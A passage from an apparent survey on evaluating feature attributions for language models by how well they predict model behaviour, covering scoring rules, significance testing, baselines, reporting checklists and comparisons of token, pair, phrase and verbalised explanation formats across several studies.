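Accuracy treats behaviour as all or nothing. If an edit lowers a model's probability of answering "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer doesn't change, although the model has become much less sure. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, a benchmark of yes/no questions on safety-related topics, therefore compare the model's actual probability of "yes", y, with the predicted probability, q. Their main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two agree and grows as they move apart:

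KL = y ln(y/q) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − q))

Suppose y is 0.55 and two predictors give different values of q:

| Predicted q | Predicted answer | By accuracy | Absolute difference | Squared difference | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | right | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 0.45 | no | wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Accuracy prefers the predictor that expected no change, and every other measure prefers the one that was nearly right about the probability.

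Probability scores are also useful for yes-or-no behaviour when the predictor outputs a probability. If it assigns probability q to z = 1, the log score is ln q when z = 1 and ln(1 − q) when z = 0, and higher is better. The Brier score is (z − q)², and lower is better. If z = 1, predictions of 0.9 and 0.6 are equally correct by accuracy, but their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.16. If z = 0, the more confident prediction scores worse, with a Brier score of 0.81 against 0.36.

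The log score and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, so a predictor gets the best expected score by stating its real belief. KL divergence is proper too, because it is the log score with the sign reversed and the model's own uncertainty subtracted. The absolute difference isn't proper. A predictor that believes there is a 60% chance that z = 1 expects an absolute error of 0.48 from saying 0.6 but only 0.40 from saying 1, so it does better by exaggerating. Mills and colleagues still report the absolute difference because it is easier to understand and can't exceed 1. The log score has no such limit, and a single prediction of 0 for something that then happens makes the average infinite. Software usually avoids this by keeping predictions slightly away from 0 and 1, and researchers should report how far.

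None of this applies directly to a raw factor f, because f can be negative or greater than 1, and an f of 0.9 does not mean a 90% probability. Until someone fits a function from f to probabilities on separate examples, accuracy and AUC are the right scores.

### What fifty examples can show

On the yes/no questions, the pairwise method that Ye and colleagues propose had an S-ACC of 84%, and the best token attributions had 72%. Twelve points sounds like a lot, but it is 42 correct predictions against 36. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n examples is

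√(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives 5.2 points for 84% and 6.3 points for 72%. The 95% intervals run from about 74% to 94% and from about 60% to 84%. They would be wider still if they allowed for the choice of threshold.

Those intervals overlap, but both methods made predictions about the same 50 base examples, so a better test compares them example by example. Only the examples that one method gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose the pairwise method is right on six examples that the token method misses, and the reverse never happens. Six fair coin flips would all land the same way 3% of the time. If the split is instead ten to four, the difference is still six, but fourteen flips would split at least that unevenly 18% of the time. The two accuracies alone can't distinguish these cases, so papers should publish the counts or the individual predictions.

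A paired bootstrap handles the same problem for any score, including AUC and normalised gain. It works like this:

1. Draw 50 base examples at random from the original 50, allowing repeats.
2. Score both methods on that draw and record the difference.
3. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the range excludes 0, the data favour one method. Ye and colleagues used bootstrap tests and found their method significantly better than all three token methods that had reached 72%. The threshold should be chosen again within each draw, since otherwise the range leaves out the chance variation in that choice. If a test scores each counterfactual separately, each draw should take whole base examples with all their counterfactuals, because edits of the same passage are not independent evidence.

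Running many comparisons also makes false positives more likely. Ye and colleagues compared their method with seven alternatives on three tasks, which makes 21 tests. If there were no real differences, about one of the 21 would still pass at the 5% level. Holm's correction addresses this by requiring the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/21, the next smallest at most 0.05/20, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) also made 21 comparisons, between six kinds of explanation and a control with no explanation. Twenty were significant before the correction and 17 after it.

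With enough data, though, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Poché and colleagues found that most explanations gave statistically significant improvements, but these were small compared with the variation between datasets and settings. They recommend reporting effect sizes along with p-values. They also needed more data to measure accuracy in smaller steps, because one run gave only 20 predictions and each changed the accuracy by five percentage points. Pooling runs in groups of five reduced this to one point.

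### What to compare the score with

An S-ACC of 70% could be good or bad, depending on what simpler methods achieve. The simplest method is to always predict the more common label. This gives 52% on the yes/no questions and 56% on the bridge questions, but it could give 95% in a test where the model nearly always keeps its answer. This baseline shows how much of a method's accuracy comes from the balance of labels.

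The model's confidence is a harder baseline to beat. A model that has low confidence in its answer will probably change it after almost any edit, and we can predict that without an attribution. Confidence is at chance on the yes/no questions, but on the bridge questions it has an AUC of 65.9% and an S-ACC of 66.0%. Adding up raw scores can also make f high simply because the model is confident. An attribution that only matches this baseline may just be measuring confidence with more computation.

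Another possibility is that f depends on the text but not on the attribution. In adversarial SQuAD, a question with more names gets a higher f even from a method that gives every token the same score. If the model answers such questions more robustly, this meaningless attribution will predict its behaviour quite well. One can check for this by predicting the behaviour from features of the input alone, such as the number of tokens in P or the length of the passage. Mills and colleagues did something similar with a logistic regression that saw only a numerical summary of each question. It came close to GPT-4, which had read ten examples of the model's answers. The regression's average KL divergence was 0.11 to GPT-4's 0.10 for one of the models studied, and 0.09 to 0.08 for the other.

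Comparing a method with a random attribution tests whether it matters which parts of the input the method picks out. Shuffling the scores among the tokens of each base example gives a random attribution with the same total and spread, from which f is computed as before. For explanations in words, the equivalent is to name a random sentence instead of the highest-scoring one. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the highest-scoring sentences raised exact matches for Llama 3 by 16.9 points on average and random sentences raised them by 4.5, so about a quarter of the uplift needed no attribution.

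Random sentences probably helped because they gave the predictor parts of the passage it had not seen. The paper defines the predictor's input as including the passage, but the prompts printed in its appendix contain only the two questions, the model's answer and, in the second round, the explanation. If those were the full prompts, the predictor saw none of the passage in the first round, and a sentence quoted in the second could even contain the answer to the new question. Including the whole passage in both rounds would show how much of the remaining uplift comes from knowing what the model relied on.

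The no-explanation baseline needs the same care, because the explanation gets credit for any other information the baseline leaves out. Mayne and colleagues normally show the predictor the model's original answer both with and without the explanation. By this measure, explanations from Qwen 3 0.6B gave the smallest uplift of all 18 models. When the researchers tried a baseline with only the new question, the same model had the largest gain in the Qwen family. It gave the same answer to almost everything, so seeing its original answer helped the predictor a great deal, and the new baseline counted that help as part of the gain.

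Poché and colleagues showed that a predictor can score well without an explanation. They asked language models to predict a classifier's outputs from only the text and the names of the classes. The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct class would score 0.5. On several datasets the language models scored above 0.7, so they reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Poché and colleagues also recommend a baseline that only reveals the label, to catch explanations that score well by leaking it.

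When no explanation beats the baselines, the test may be at fault, because the predictor may be unable to use any explanation. Mills and colleagues checked for this by building an artificial model whose workings they knew. A rough description of how it weighed each part of a question cut the KL divergence of GPT-4's predictions from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation, at least of a model this simple. This strengthens the evidence against the four real explanation methods in their study, none of which reliably improved GPT-4's predictions on average.

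### What to report

Sarpong and Commey's survey of additive attributions ends with a checklist of ten things a study should state. The checklist is their proposal, not an agreed standard. The right-hand column below fills it in for an imaginary reading-comprehension test of integrated gradients.

| | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, and the output that the scores explain | The score for the word where the answer starts |
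| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any grouping, rescaling or removal of signs | Word pieces added up into words, signs kept |
| 3 | The baseline or reference input | A row of mask tokens |
| 4 | What it means for a feature to be absent | A mask token takes its place |
| 5 | The path, or the way of sampling combinations of features | A straight line in 200 steps |
| 6 | Which mathematical guarantees hold and which don't | Scores add up to the difference in output |
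| 7 | Approximation error, sample sizes and random seeds | Total within 1% of a run with 2,000 steps |
| 8 | The result of a sanity check | Scores change completely when the model's weights are random |
| 9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability | S-AUC, and the change in scores after a trivial edit |
| 10 | Known failures that could apply | Half-masked text is unlike the training data |

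The second item covers several of the decisions hidden in f, and a paper that omits it can't be reproduced even if everything else is there. But the checklist is for attributions in general, and its authors' own examples of faithfulness measures do not include predictions about edited inputs. A study that scores such predictions has more to state:

- the behavioural hypothesis, the rule for choosing P, and the formula for f, all fixed before anyone looks at the results;
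- the number of base examples, the number of counterfactuals for each, and how many base examples have z = 1;
- how the researchers chose the threshold, and on which examples;
- every baseline's score, next to the method's own;
- for each pair of methods, how many examples only one of them got right, with an interval for the difference and the number of comparisons made;
- if a person or a language model made the predictions, who or what it was, exactly what it saw in each condition, and its accuracy with and without the explanation.

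Poché and colleagues add that studies using language models as predictors should include several and report each one's results separately. An average over five predictors could hide that the explanations made one of them worse at predicting.

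## Which methods and output formats predict behaviour best?

Ye and colleagues applied their procedure to seven attribution methods, four that score single tokens (LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DiffMask) and three that score pairs of tokens. The best results came from their own pairwise method, which they made by changing how an earlier method handles the network's layers.

### Scoring the links between words

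Most language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. In each layer, every token position draws information from the other positions, and an attention weight Aᵢⱼ sets how much token i draws from token j. Each layer has several sets of these weights, called heads.

A large attention weight does not mean that a link between tokens mattered to the output. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a BERT model used to detect whether one sentence contradicts another. In one attention head, the links to the separator token between the sentences had large weights but contributed little to the prediction. The links that contributed most joined "don't" in the first sentence to "I know" in the second.

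Their method, attention attribution, therefore combines each weight with the output's sensitivity to it. It works like integrated gradients, except that it varies the attention weights instead of the words:

score(A) = A × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A dα

Here F is the model's output, and the multiplication is done link by link, so each link gets its own score. As α rises from 0 to 1, attention between tokens goes from none to normal. A link scores high if its weight is large and the output is sensitive to it over that range. Hao and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps. As a check, they switched off the two highest-scoring heads in every layer of BERT, and its accuracy fell sharply.

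They write the formula for the heads of one layer, but Ye and colleagues describe the method as scaling the attention in all layers at once. Ye and colleagues see this as a problem because integrated gradients assumes that each input can vary independently of the others, as the words of a sentence can. The attention weights in upper layers depend on the output of lower layers. Setting the weights in every layer at the same time overrides this dependence and distorts the gradients for the lower layers.

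A toy network with two layers and one link in each shows the effect. The lower link has weight a, the upper link has weight b, and the output is a × b. The network always sets b equal to a. On the real input both are 1, so the output is 1. Removing the lower link reduces the output to 0, so this link should score 1.

- If we scale both links together, b is held at α while we take the gradient for a. That gradient is α, which averages ½ between 0 and 1, so the lower link scores only ½.
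- If we scale a alone and let the network compute b, the output is a². Its gradient is 2α, which averages 1, so the lower link scores 1.

Ye and colleagues therefore scale one layer at a time:

score(Aₗ) = Aₗ × ∫₀¹ ∂Fₗ(αAₗ)/∂Aₗ dα

Fₗ is the model with the attention of layer l scaled by α and all other layers computing their attention as usual. The score sᵢⱼ of a pair of tokens is the sum over all heads and layers. With 12 layers and 20 steps, the method needs 240 gradient calculations instead of 20. The scores also no longer add up to the output. In the toy network, the upper link scores 1 as well, so the total is 2 for an output of 1.

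### The 2021 results

Each cell of the table gives S-ACC, followed by S-AUC in brackets, both in per cent.

| Method | Unit scored | Yes/no questions | Bridge questions | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More common label | none | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model's confidence | none | 64.0 (49.8) | 66.0 (65.9) | 58.3 (57.8) |
| LIME | token | 72.0 (73.6) | 74.0 (71.4) | 67.7 (68.3) |
| SHAP | token | 72.0 (70.5) | 76.0 (75.0) | 65.9 (68.3) |
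| Integrated gradients | token | 72.0 (75.2) | 72.0 (77.9) | 61.6 (61.1) |
| DiffMask | token | 66.0 (60.2) | 68.0 (62.3) | 57.6 (53.6) |
| Archipelago | pair | 56.0 (53.2) | 62.0 (57.5) | 58.6 (56.2) |
| Attention attribution, all layers at once | pair | 66.0 (63.6) | 72.0 (79.1) | 69.4 (72.5) |
| Attention attribution, layer by layer | pair | 84.0 (87.9) | 78.0 (81.7) | 70.0 (72.1) |

The layer-by-layer method has the highest accuracy on all three tasks, but its lead is large only on the yes/no questions, where it scores 84.0% and the best token methods score 72.0%. On the bridge questions it leads by 78.0% to 76.0%, or 39 correct predictions to 38, and it had no significant advantage over SHAP or integrated gradients in bootstrap tests. On adversarial SQuAD it leads LIME by 2.3 points, or about six of the 276 base examples. That task had more examples, and the method was significantly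 better than every token method there, but not significantly better than the version that scales all layers at once.

None of the four token methods is best on all three tasks. Integrated gradients has the highest AUC on both kinds of HotpotQA question, but on adversarial SQuAD it falls well behind LIME and SHAP. DiffMask is weak on all three tasks. According to Ye and colleagues, this is because it is designed to learn which tokens the model needs to keep, so it gives many of them a high score and barely distinguishes important tokens from very important ones.

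They take the results as evidence that pairwise attributions suit reading comprehension better, because the task depends on how words act together. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the other two pairwise methods both scored below at least three of the four token methods on the yes/no questions. Attention attribution with all layers scaled at once reached 66.0%. Archipelago reached 56.0%, or 28 correct out of 50, while ordering the examples at random and picking the best threshold would average about 29 correct.

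Archipelago's poor result probably comes from the inputs it relies on. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, designed it to give interpretable scores to groups of features, and they tested it against annotation labels instead of changes in behaviour. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, sets out the formula for the score of a group I:

φ(I) = f(x with everything outside I replaced by the baseline) − f(baseline)

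For a pair of tokens in a 200-token input, this means masking the other 198. A question-answering model would have to respond to only "both" and "documentary", and its output on such a fragment reveals little about what it does with a whole passage. LIME and SHAP also remove words and both still reached 72.0%, but they average over many copies of the text, some nearly complete.

Another reason to doubt that the pairwise format produced the 84% is that the linking heuristic makes almost no use of which word links to which. It adds up the scores of all pairs that include a token from P. We could get nearly the same result by giving each token the total of its links to and from every other token, then adding up these totals for the tokens in P. The only difference is that this method counts pairs inside P twice, which affects 4 pairs out of 796 when P has two tokens. An ordinary heat map of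 those totals would therefore have predicted the model's behaviour almost equally well. The advantage on the yes/no questions lies in where the scores come from (attention, one layer at a time).

Testing whether knowing the individual links improves predictions would require a factor that uses them, such as a count of only the links between the property words and the question.

All of these results come from RoBERTa models that Ye and colleagues trained, one for each dataset. They also reordered the paragraphs in the passage, which often changed the model's answer. None of the methods could have predicted this, since a score for a word or a link does not measure the effect of its position.

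### Tokens, pairs and phrases with the same number of words

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares the formats. It uses BERT and BART, a language model from 2019, on two tasks in which a model must relate two pieces of text. In SNLI, the model decides whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. In FEVER, it makes the same decision about a piece of evidence and a claim.

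Scores for each format came from Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients. The pairwise version of integrated gradients was the layer-by-layer method of Ye and colleagues, the 2021 winner, so this study also tests that method on new tasks. Each pair joined a token in one text to a token in the other.

The third format was pairs of phrases. Sun and colleagues treated the tokens as points in a network and used the pair scores as the strengths of the connections. They then ran Louvain community detection, a standard algorithm that finds groups with strong connections inside and weak ones outside. In each text, neighbouring words from the same group form a phrase, and each phrase pair gets the average score of its token pairs.

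*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun's doctoral thesis, illustrates the formats with a FEVER claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. A token attribution might highlight "California", while a pairwise attribution might link "USA" with "California". A phrase-pair attribution might link "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County".

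In this example, the top item contains one word in a token attribution, two in a pairwise attribution and ten in a phrase-pair attribution. If a predictor did better with the phrases, it might only be because they show more of the text that matters. Sun and colleagues therefore count the distinct tokens in each input's top phrase pair and let the other formats show the same number. Here, a token attribution would show its ten highest-scoring words, and a pairwise attribution would show enough of its top pairs to cover ten different words.

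The control equalises only the number of words. The phrase pairs determine how many words a token attribution includes, so it may have to include its eighth-, ninth- and tenth-ranked words even if only two scored high. Markers in the text also show which words or phrases belong together, whereas a token attribution doesn't group words.

To measure simulatability, they trained predictors with the same architecture as the model. One predictor learned to reproduce the model's labels from the plain text. For each method and format, a separate predictor learned to do so from text with an explanation inserted. All of them then predicted the model's labels on new inputs. The uplift is the difference in F1 between a predictor given explanations and the plain-text predictor, with F1 computed against the model's labels.

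The table gives the uplift in F1 points when the explanation takes the form of brackets and rank numbers around the chosen words.

| Model and dataset | Scores from | Tokens | Token pairs | Phrase pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | Shapley values | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| | Attention | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| | Integrated gradients | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| BERT, FEVER | Shapley values | 3.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
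| | Attention | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| | Integrated gradients | 1.7 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| BART, SNLI | Shapley values | 8.3 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| | Attention | 1.5 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| | Integrated gradients | 5.9 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| BART, FEVER | Shapley values | 6.7 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| | Attention | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Average | | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

Phrase pairs give the largest uplift in 10 of the 12 rows (Sun and colleagues count nine), and both exceptions use Shapley values. Token pairs do no better than single tokens on average and do worse in seven rows, so the benefit of phrase pairs seems to come from having whole phrases.

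With both models, the layer-by-layer method does better than integrated gradients on single tokens for FEVER and worse for SNLI. The same split appears when the explanation goes at the end of the text instead of into brackets. FEVER is closer to reading comprehension, since the model has to find the part of the evidence that bears on the claim. Scores for links may be useful for this kind of task, though two datasets are too few to be sure.

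How the explanation is inserted can matter as much as its format. With BERT on SNLI, moving the single tokens chosen by integrated gradients from brackets to the end of the text raised their uplift from 1.3 to 3.7 points, just above the 3.5 points for phrase pairs. With the explanation at the end, phrase pairs have the largest uplift in eight of the 12 comparisons. Sun and colleagues report these scores without intervals, so it is unclear how many of the smaller gaps would remain after retraining the predictors.

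This test is also easier in one respect than predicting the effect of an edit, because the predictor receives an explanation of the same input whose label it must predict. The scores used to make that explanation depend on the model's output, so where the brackets fall could hint at the label, even though the bracketed words were already in the text.

Phrase pairs did not win on every property that Sun and colleagues measured:

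| Property | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Uplift of a trained predictor | Phrase pairs best in most cases |
| Comprehensiveness | How often the label changes when the chosen words are masked | Tokens best in 7 of 12 cases, token pairs in 5 |
| Sufficiency | How often the label stays the same when only the chosen words are left | Phrase pairs best in 7 of 12 cases, tokens in 3 |
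| Agreement with people | Overlap with words or phrases that annotators marked | Phrase pairs and token pairs ahead of tokens |
| Complexity | How evenly the scores are spread | Tokens and phrase pairs about equal, token pairs more complex |

Comprehensiveness and simulatability give different results because a phrase includes words such as "the" and "in". Masking these words has little effect on the label, but a predictor can make more sense of a phrase than of scattered words. The two measures also give different results for the 2021 winner. Masking the words in its top pairs usually changed the label less often than masking random words, but its pairs helped a predictor in every row of the table. A method's rank on a masking test is therefore a poor guide to its rank on a prediction test.

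Sun's 2026 thesis reprints the comparison with its scientific content unchanged, so the evidence on formats is still about BERT and BART. For newer models, the thesis relies on *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025), which covers only token attributions. It tested five generative language models on factual questions, each paired with a passage that contradicted what the models had learned in training. One passage, for example, placed the headquarters of a Welsh football club in Ankara. If a model answers "Ankara", the answer must have come from the passage, so the researchers knew that a good attribution should point there.

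One of their scores measures how much the highest attribution scores, X, reveal about whether the model answered from the passage or from memory, Y:

normalised mutual information = I(Y; X) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the source of the answer, and I(Y; X) is the part that knowing the scores removes. The result is 0 if the scores are uninformative and 1 if they fully determine the source.

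On this and their other measures, integrated gradients and raw attention weights did poorly in most settings. The best method, which the researchers built for the purpose, takes its scores from the attention head that matters most for using the passage. All four methods became less accurate as passages grew longer. With two passages, integrated gradients and word deletion tended to favour the later one, while the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. So the fairly good results of integrated gradients on RoBERTa in 2021 are no reason to expect the same on a current generative model.

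### Attributions put into words

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth compare attributions with explanations that a model writes itself. They tested three small open chat models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, on 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage can't answer. GPT-5-mini, acting as the judge, predicted each model's answer to the second question with and without an explanation of its answer to the first.

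The attributions come from MExGen, a method for generative models that removes pieces of the passage and measures how the probability of the model's answer changes. It scores whole sentences first, then the words within the highest-scoring sentence. Hong and Roth put the results into fixed templates. In one example, a model was asked who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805 and answered "Arthur Woolf". The sentence template quotes in full the sentence the model mainly relied on, and the token template names "Arthur" as the most important token.

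They also asked GPT-4o-mini to turn the attribution into a single fluent sentence. They collected two kinds of explanation from the models themselves, a justification written after the answer and step-by-step reasoning written before it. The table shows the change in exact matches, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
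| The same sentence plus its top token | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Highest-scoring token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Fluent rewriting | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Showing the judge the three highest-scoring sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. The average gain from tokens stayed close to zero even when the judge saw three of them.

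The length of the explanation does not account for these differences. For Llama, the rewritten explanations and the step-by-step reasoning both average about 31 words, but the rewritten explanations gain 1.7 points and the reasoning gains 24.0. The information lost in rewriting is a better clue. In the Woolf example, the full sentence also mentions that in 1804 he invented a way to reduce the heating and cooling in the engine, which the rewritten version omits. Apart from calling Woolf a British engineer, the rewritten version only repeats what the judge already knew from the first question and its answer, so it offers little help with a question about anything else in the passage.

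This suggests that the judge benefits from learning what is in the passage, which would also explain the 4.5 points that random sentences gained for Llama. The remaining 12.4 points of the sentence gain depend on MExGen's choice of sentence. In the combined format, random choices gained 4.0 points, compared with 8.9 for the real attributions. Random tokens did as badly as those from the real attributions.

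Even those 12.4 points may not all reflect insight into the model. The top sentence usually answers the first question, and a second question about the same passage may well concern the same sentence. A random sentence is less likely to be relevant to either question. A fairer control would show the judge the sentence that best answers the first question, chosen without reference to the model.

Hong and Roth's comparison between sentences and tokens also lacks the safeguard Sun and colleagues introduced. The sentence explanations average 36 words for Llama, while the token explanations are a fixed phrase plus one word from the passage. To separate the effect of the format from the effect of the amount of text revealed, Hong and Roth would have had to show about as many top-scoring tokens as the sentence contains.

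Adding one token to the sentence explanation cut the gain for Llama from 16.9 to 8.9 points with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The judge still had the whole sentence, so the loss must come from how the wording affected it. Switching the judge to DeepSeek-R1 cut the gain to 3.9 points for both versions, while step-by-step reasoning kept most of its gain, at 17.9 points.

### Does a rationale describe the model or the passage?

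Step-by-step reasoning gave the largest gains with both judges. To find out how much of this came from information about the particular model, Hong and Roth gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. These are the gains in exact matches, in percentage points:

| Reasoning written by | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
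| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Giving the judge Llama's reasoning improves its predictions by 24.0 points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information about the model.

Comparing 24.0 with 18.2 overstates the second part, because the two figures are for predictions about different models, and predictions of Mistral's answers improve less whichever model's reasoning is used. Comparisons within a column are better because the answers to be predicted stay the same. There, a model's own reasoning beats the average of the other two models' by 3.1 points for Llama, 1.5 for Mistral and 1.3 for Qwen. Reasoning from models that did not produce the answers therefore gives between 87% and 94% of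 the gain.

In one published example, the judge had to predict a model's answer when asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the judge predicted the answer would be 1890. The model's earlier reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and after seeing this, the judge correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. Any model that had read the passage carefully could have supplied the same fact.

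The test can't prove that the shared part is only about the passage. If the three models reason in similar ways, one model's rationale may also accurately describe another's reasoning. But such a rationale does little to help a user learn how one model differs from another, even if its uplift is large.

Hong and Roth also tested prediction with explanations available only during training. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B, to imitate each chat model's answers, with or without also training it on the explanations, and then tested it on the second questions. Training on attributions changed exact matches by −1.0 to +0.2 points. Training on step-by-step reasoning added 15.3 points for Llama but only 3.3 for Mistral.

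In this test, the predictor learned nothing from the attributions that helped it on new questions. Sun and colleagues' trained predictors did perform better with attributions, but they had an explanation for every input they were tested on. This fits the view that an attribution gives information about the model's behaviour on one input and little about its behaviour on others.

### Why the numbers do not combine

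The best results came from a method that scores links on the yes/no questions, from pairs of phrases in the 2024 comparison, and from whole sentences among the verbalised attributions. In none of the three studies did a list of high-scoring single tokens do best. The evidence for a general preference for larger units comes mainly from the 2024 study, the only one that held the number of revealed words equal, where phrase pairs beat tokens by an average of 1.6 points. None of the three studies supports the claim that pairs of tokens are better than single tokens.

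The choice of method within a format often matters more than the format. Pairwise methods scored from 56.0% to 84.0% on the same 50 yes/no questions. For BART on SNLI, single-token attributions gained 8.3 points with Shapley values and 1.5 with attention weights.

It would be wrong to average the results or to rank all the methods on one scale, because the studies measured different things:

| | Ye and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Hong and Roth |
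|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to predict | Whether the answer changes when the passage is edited | The label of a new input | The answer to another question on the same passage |
| Predictor | A threshold on f | A trained copy of BERT or BART | GPT-5-mini |
| Input that the explanation is about | The base example | The new input itself | The first question |
| Score | Accuracy | Gain in F1 | Gain in exact matches |
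| Score without an explanation | 52% to 56% from the more common label | 73.4 to 84.7 F1 | Varies with the model |

The 84% accuracy and the 16.9-point gain are not comparable, because the accuracy includes whatever a predictor could get right without an attribution and the gain excludes it. Subtracting a baseline from the 84% would not make them comparable. The result would be 32 points if the baseline were the share of the more common label and 20 points if it were the accuracy of predicting from the model's confidence, and both results depend on a threshold that was fitted to the test examples.

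The predictors also differ in what they can use. A threshold on f uses only one sum from an attribution, so readable phrases don't help it. GPT-5-mini can read a sentence but never receives the scores. Phrases and sentences could therefore be the better format for a predictor that reads text, yet make no difference to a rule that only adds up numbers. A test of this would use one model, one set of edited inputs and one set of underlying scores, and give the scores to each kind of predictor as tokens, pairs and phrases. Sun and colleagues came closest by deriving their phrase pairs from the same scores as their token pairs, but they didn't test whether their predictors could predict the effect of an edit.

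## Can the linking heuristic be learned from data?

A hand-written linking heuristic compares one number, f, with a threshold. If the researcher picks the wrong tokens for P, or adds up scores that should stay separate, a good attribution method can look useless. The researcher can instead compute many factors from each attribution and train a classifier to combine them, using examples where the behaviour is already known.

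When the linking heuristic is learned, a failure to predict the model's behaviour is better evidence that the attribution scores contain nothing useful, because training a classifier searches through a very large number of rules. A success is harder to interpret, because the classifier may have learned a rule that no reader would apply. Suppose an attribution method gave every score the wrong sign. Its heat maps would mislead readers, and a hand-written threshold would rank the examples in reverse, but a trained classifier would treat low scores as high ones and predict as accurately as if the signs were correct.

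### From one factor to 78

Ye and Durrett took a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and gave it questions from other datasets, where it makes many mistakes. They then trained a much simpler model, a calibrator, to predict whether each answer is right. The attribution explains the same input that the prediction is about, so this test involves no counterfactual. The label depends on both the correct answer and the model's answer.

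They give each token one or more properties, such as being in the question or being a proper noun in the question. Each property v yields one feature:

F(v) = Σ φᵢ, over all tokens i that have property v

Here φᵢ is the token's score from LIME or SHAP. This is the same sum as the hand-written f, with a different set P for each property. The input has three segments (question, passage and answer) and the tagging software uses 25 parts of speech, so there are 3 + 3 × 25 = 78 features. The hand-written rule for adversarial SQuAD used only the proper nouns and numbers in the question.

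The calibrator is a random forest, which combines the predictions of several hundred decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests, such as whether F for proper nouns in the question is above 0.3 and, if so, whether the model's confidence is above 0.8. A hand-written threshold is a tree with a single test. Ye and Durrett trained the calibrator on 500 examples from the new dataset, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

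The table gives the calibrator's accuracy, with AUC in brackets, both in per cent.

| Information given to the calibrator | Features | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence only | 1 | 62.6 (70.9) | 67.0 (76.7) | 63.1 (75.7) |
| Top five probabilities, lengths of passage and answer | 7 | 63.2 (76.8) | 70.6 (76.6) | 64.5 (76.8) |
| The same, plus token properties without attributions | 85 | 63.6 (77.4) | 71.2 (77.6) | 64.7 (76.6) |
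| The same, plus LIME attributions | 163 | 70.3 (83.9) | 72.0 (78.7) | 65.7 (78.2) |
| The same, plus SHAP attributions | 163 | 69.3 (82.9) | 71.8 (78.2) | 65.3 (77.8) |

This AUC is the F1 of the model's answers, averaged as the share of questions it answers grows from none to all, starting with those on which the calibrator is most confident. It is not the area under the ROC curve. A random ranking would give the model's ordinary F1, which is 68.0 on adversarial SQuAD, 62.1 on TriviaQA and 66.3 on HotpotQA. A score of 100 is impossible because the model eventually has to answer the questions it gets wrong.

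### What the attributions add

The calibrator with LIME beats the model's confidence by 7.7 points of accuracy on adversarial SQuAD, 5.0 on TriviaQA and 2.6 on HotpotQA. Some of this gain may come from the text alone, so the attributions are better judged against a calibrator that has the same token properties but no attributions. Compared with this baseline, LIME adds 6.7 points on adversarial SQuAD, 1.0 on HotpotQA and 0.8 on TriviaQA, where the baseline already achieves 4.2 of the 5.0-point gain.

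Adversarial SQuAD is different because the kinds of words in the text help little in predicting whether the distracting sentence fooled the model. This calibrator's most important feature was the attribution to proper nouns in the question, so it learned nearly the same rule that Ye, Nair and Durrett had written by hand. With LIME, the model averaged an F1 of 92.3 on the quarter of questions that the calibrator ranked highest, about the same as on ordinary SQuAD.

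Even in this comparison, some of the gain might come just from knowing how stable the answer is when words are missing. Ye and Durrett computed the attributions by running the model on 2,048 masked copies of each input, and the baseline has none of those outputs. Adding the share of masked copies with an unchanged answer to the baseline would show how much of the gain depends on which words get high scores.

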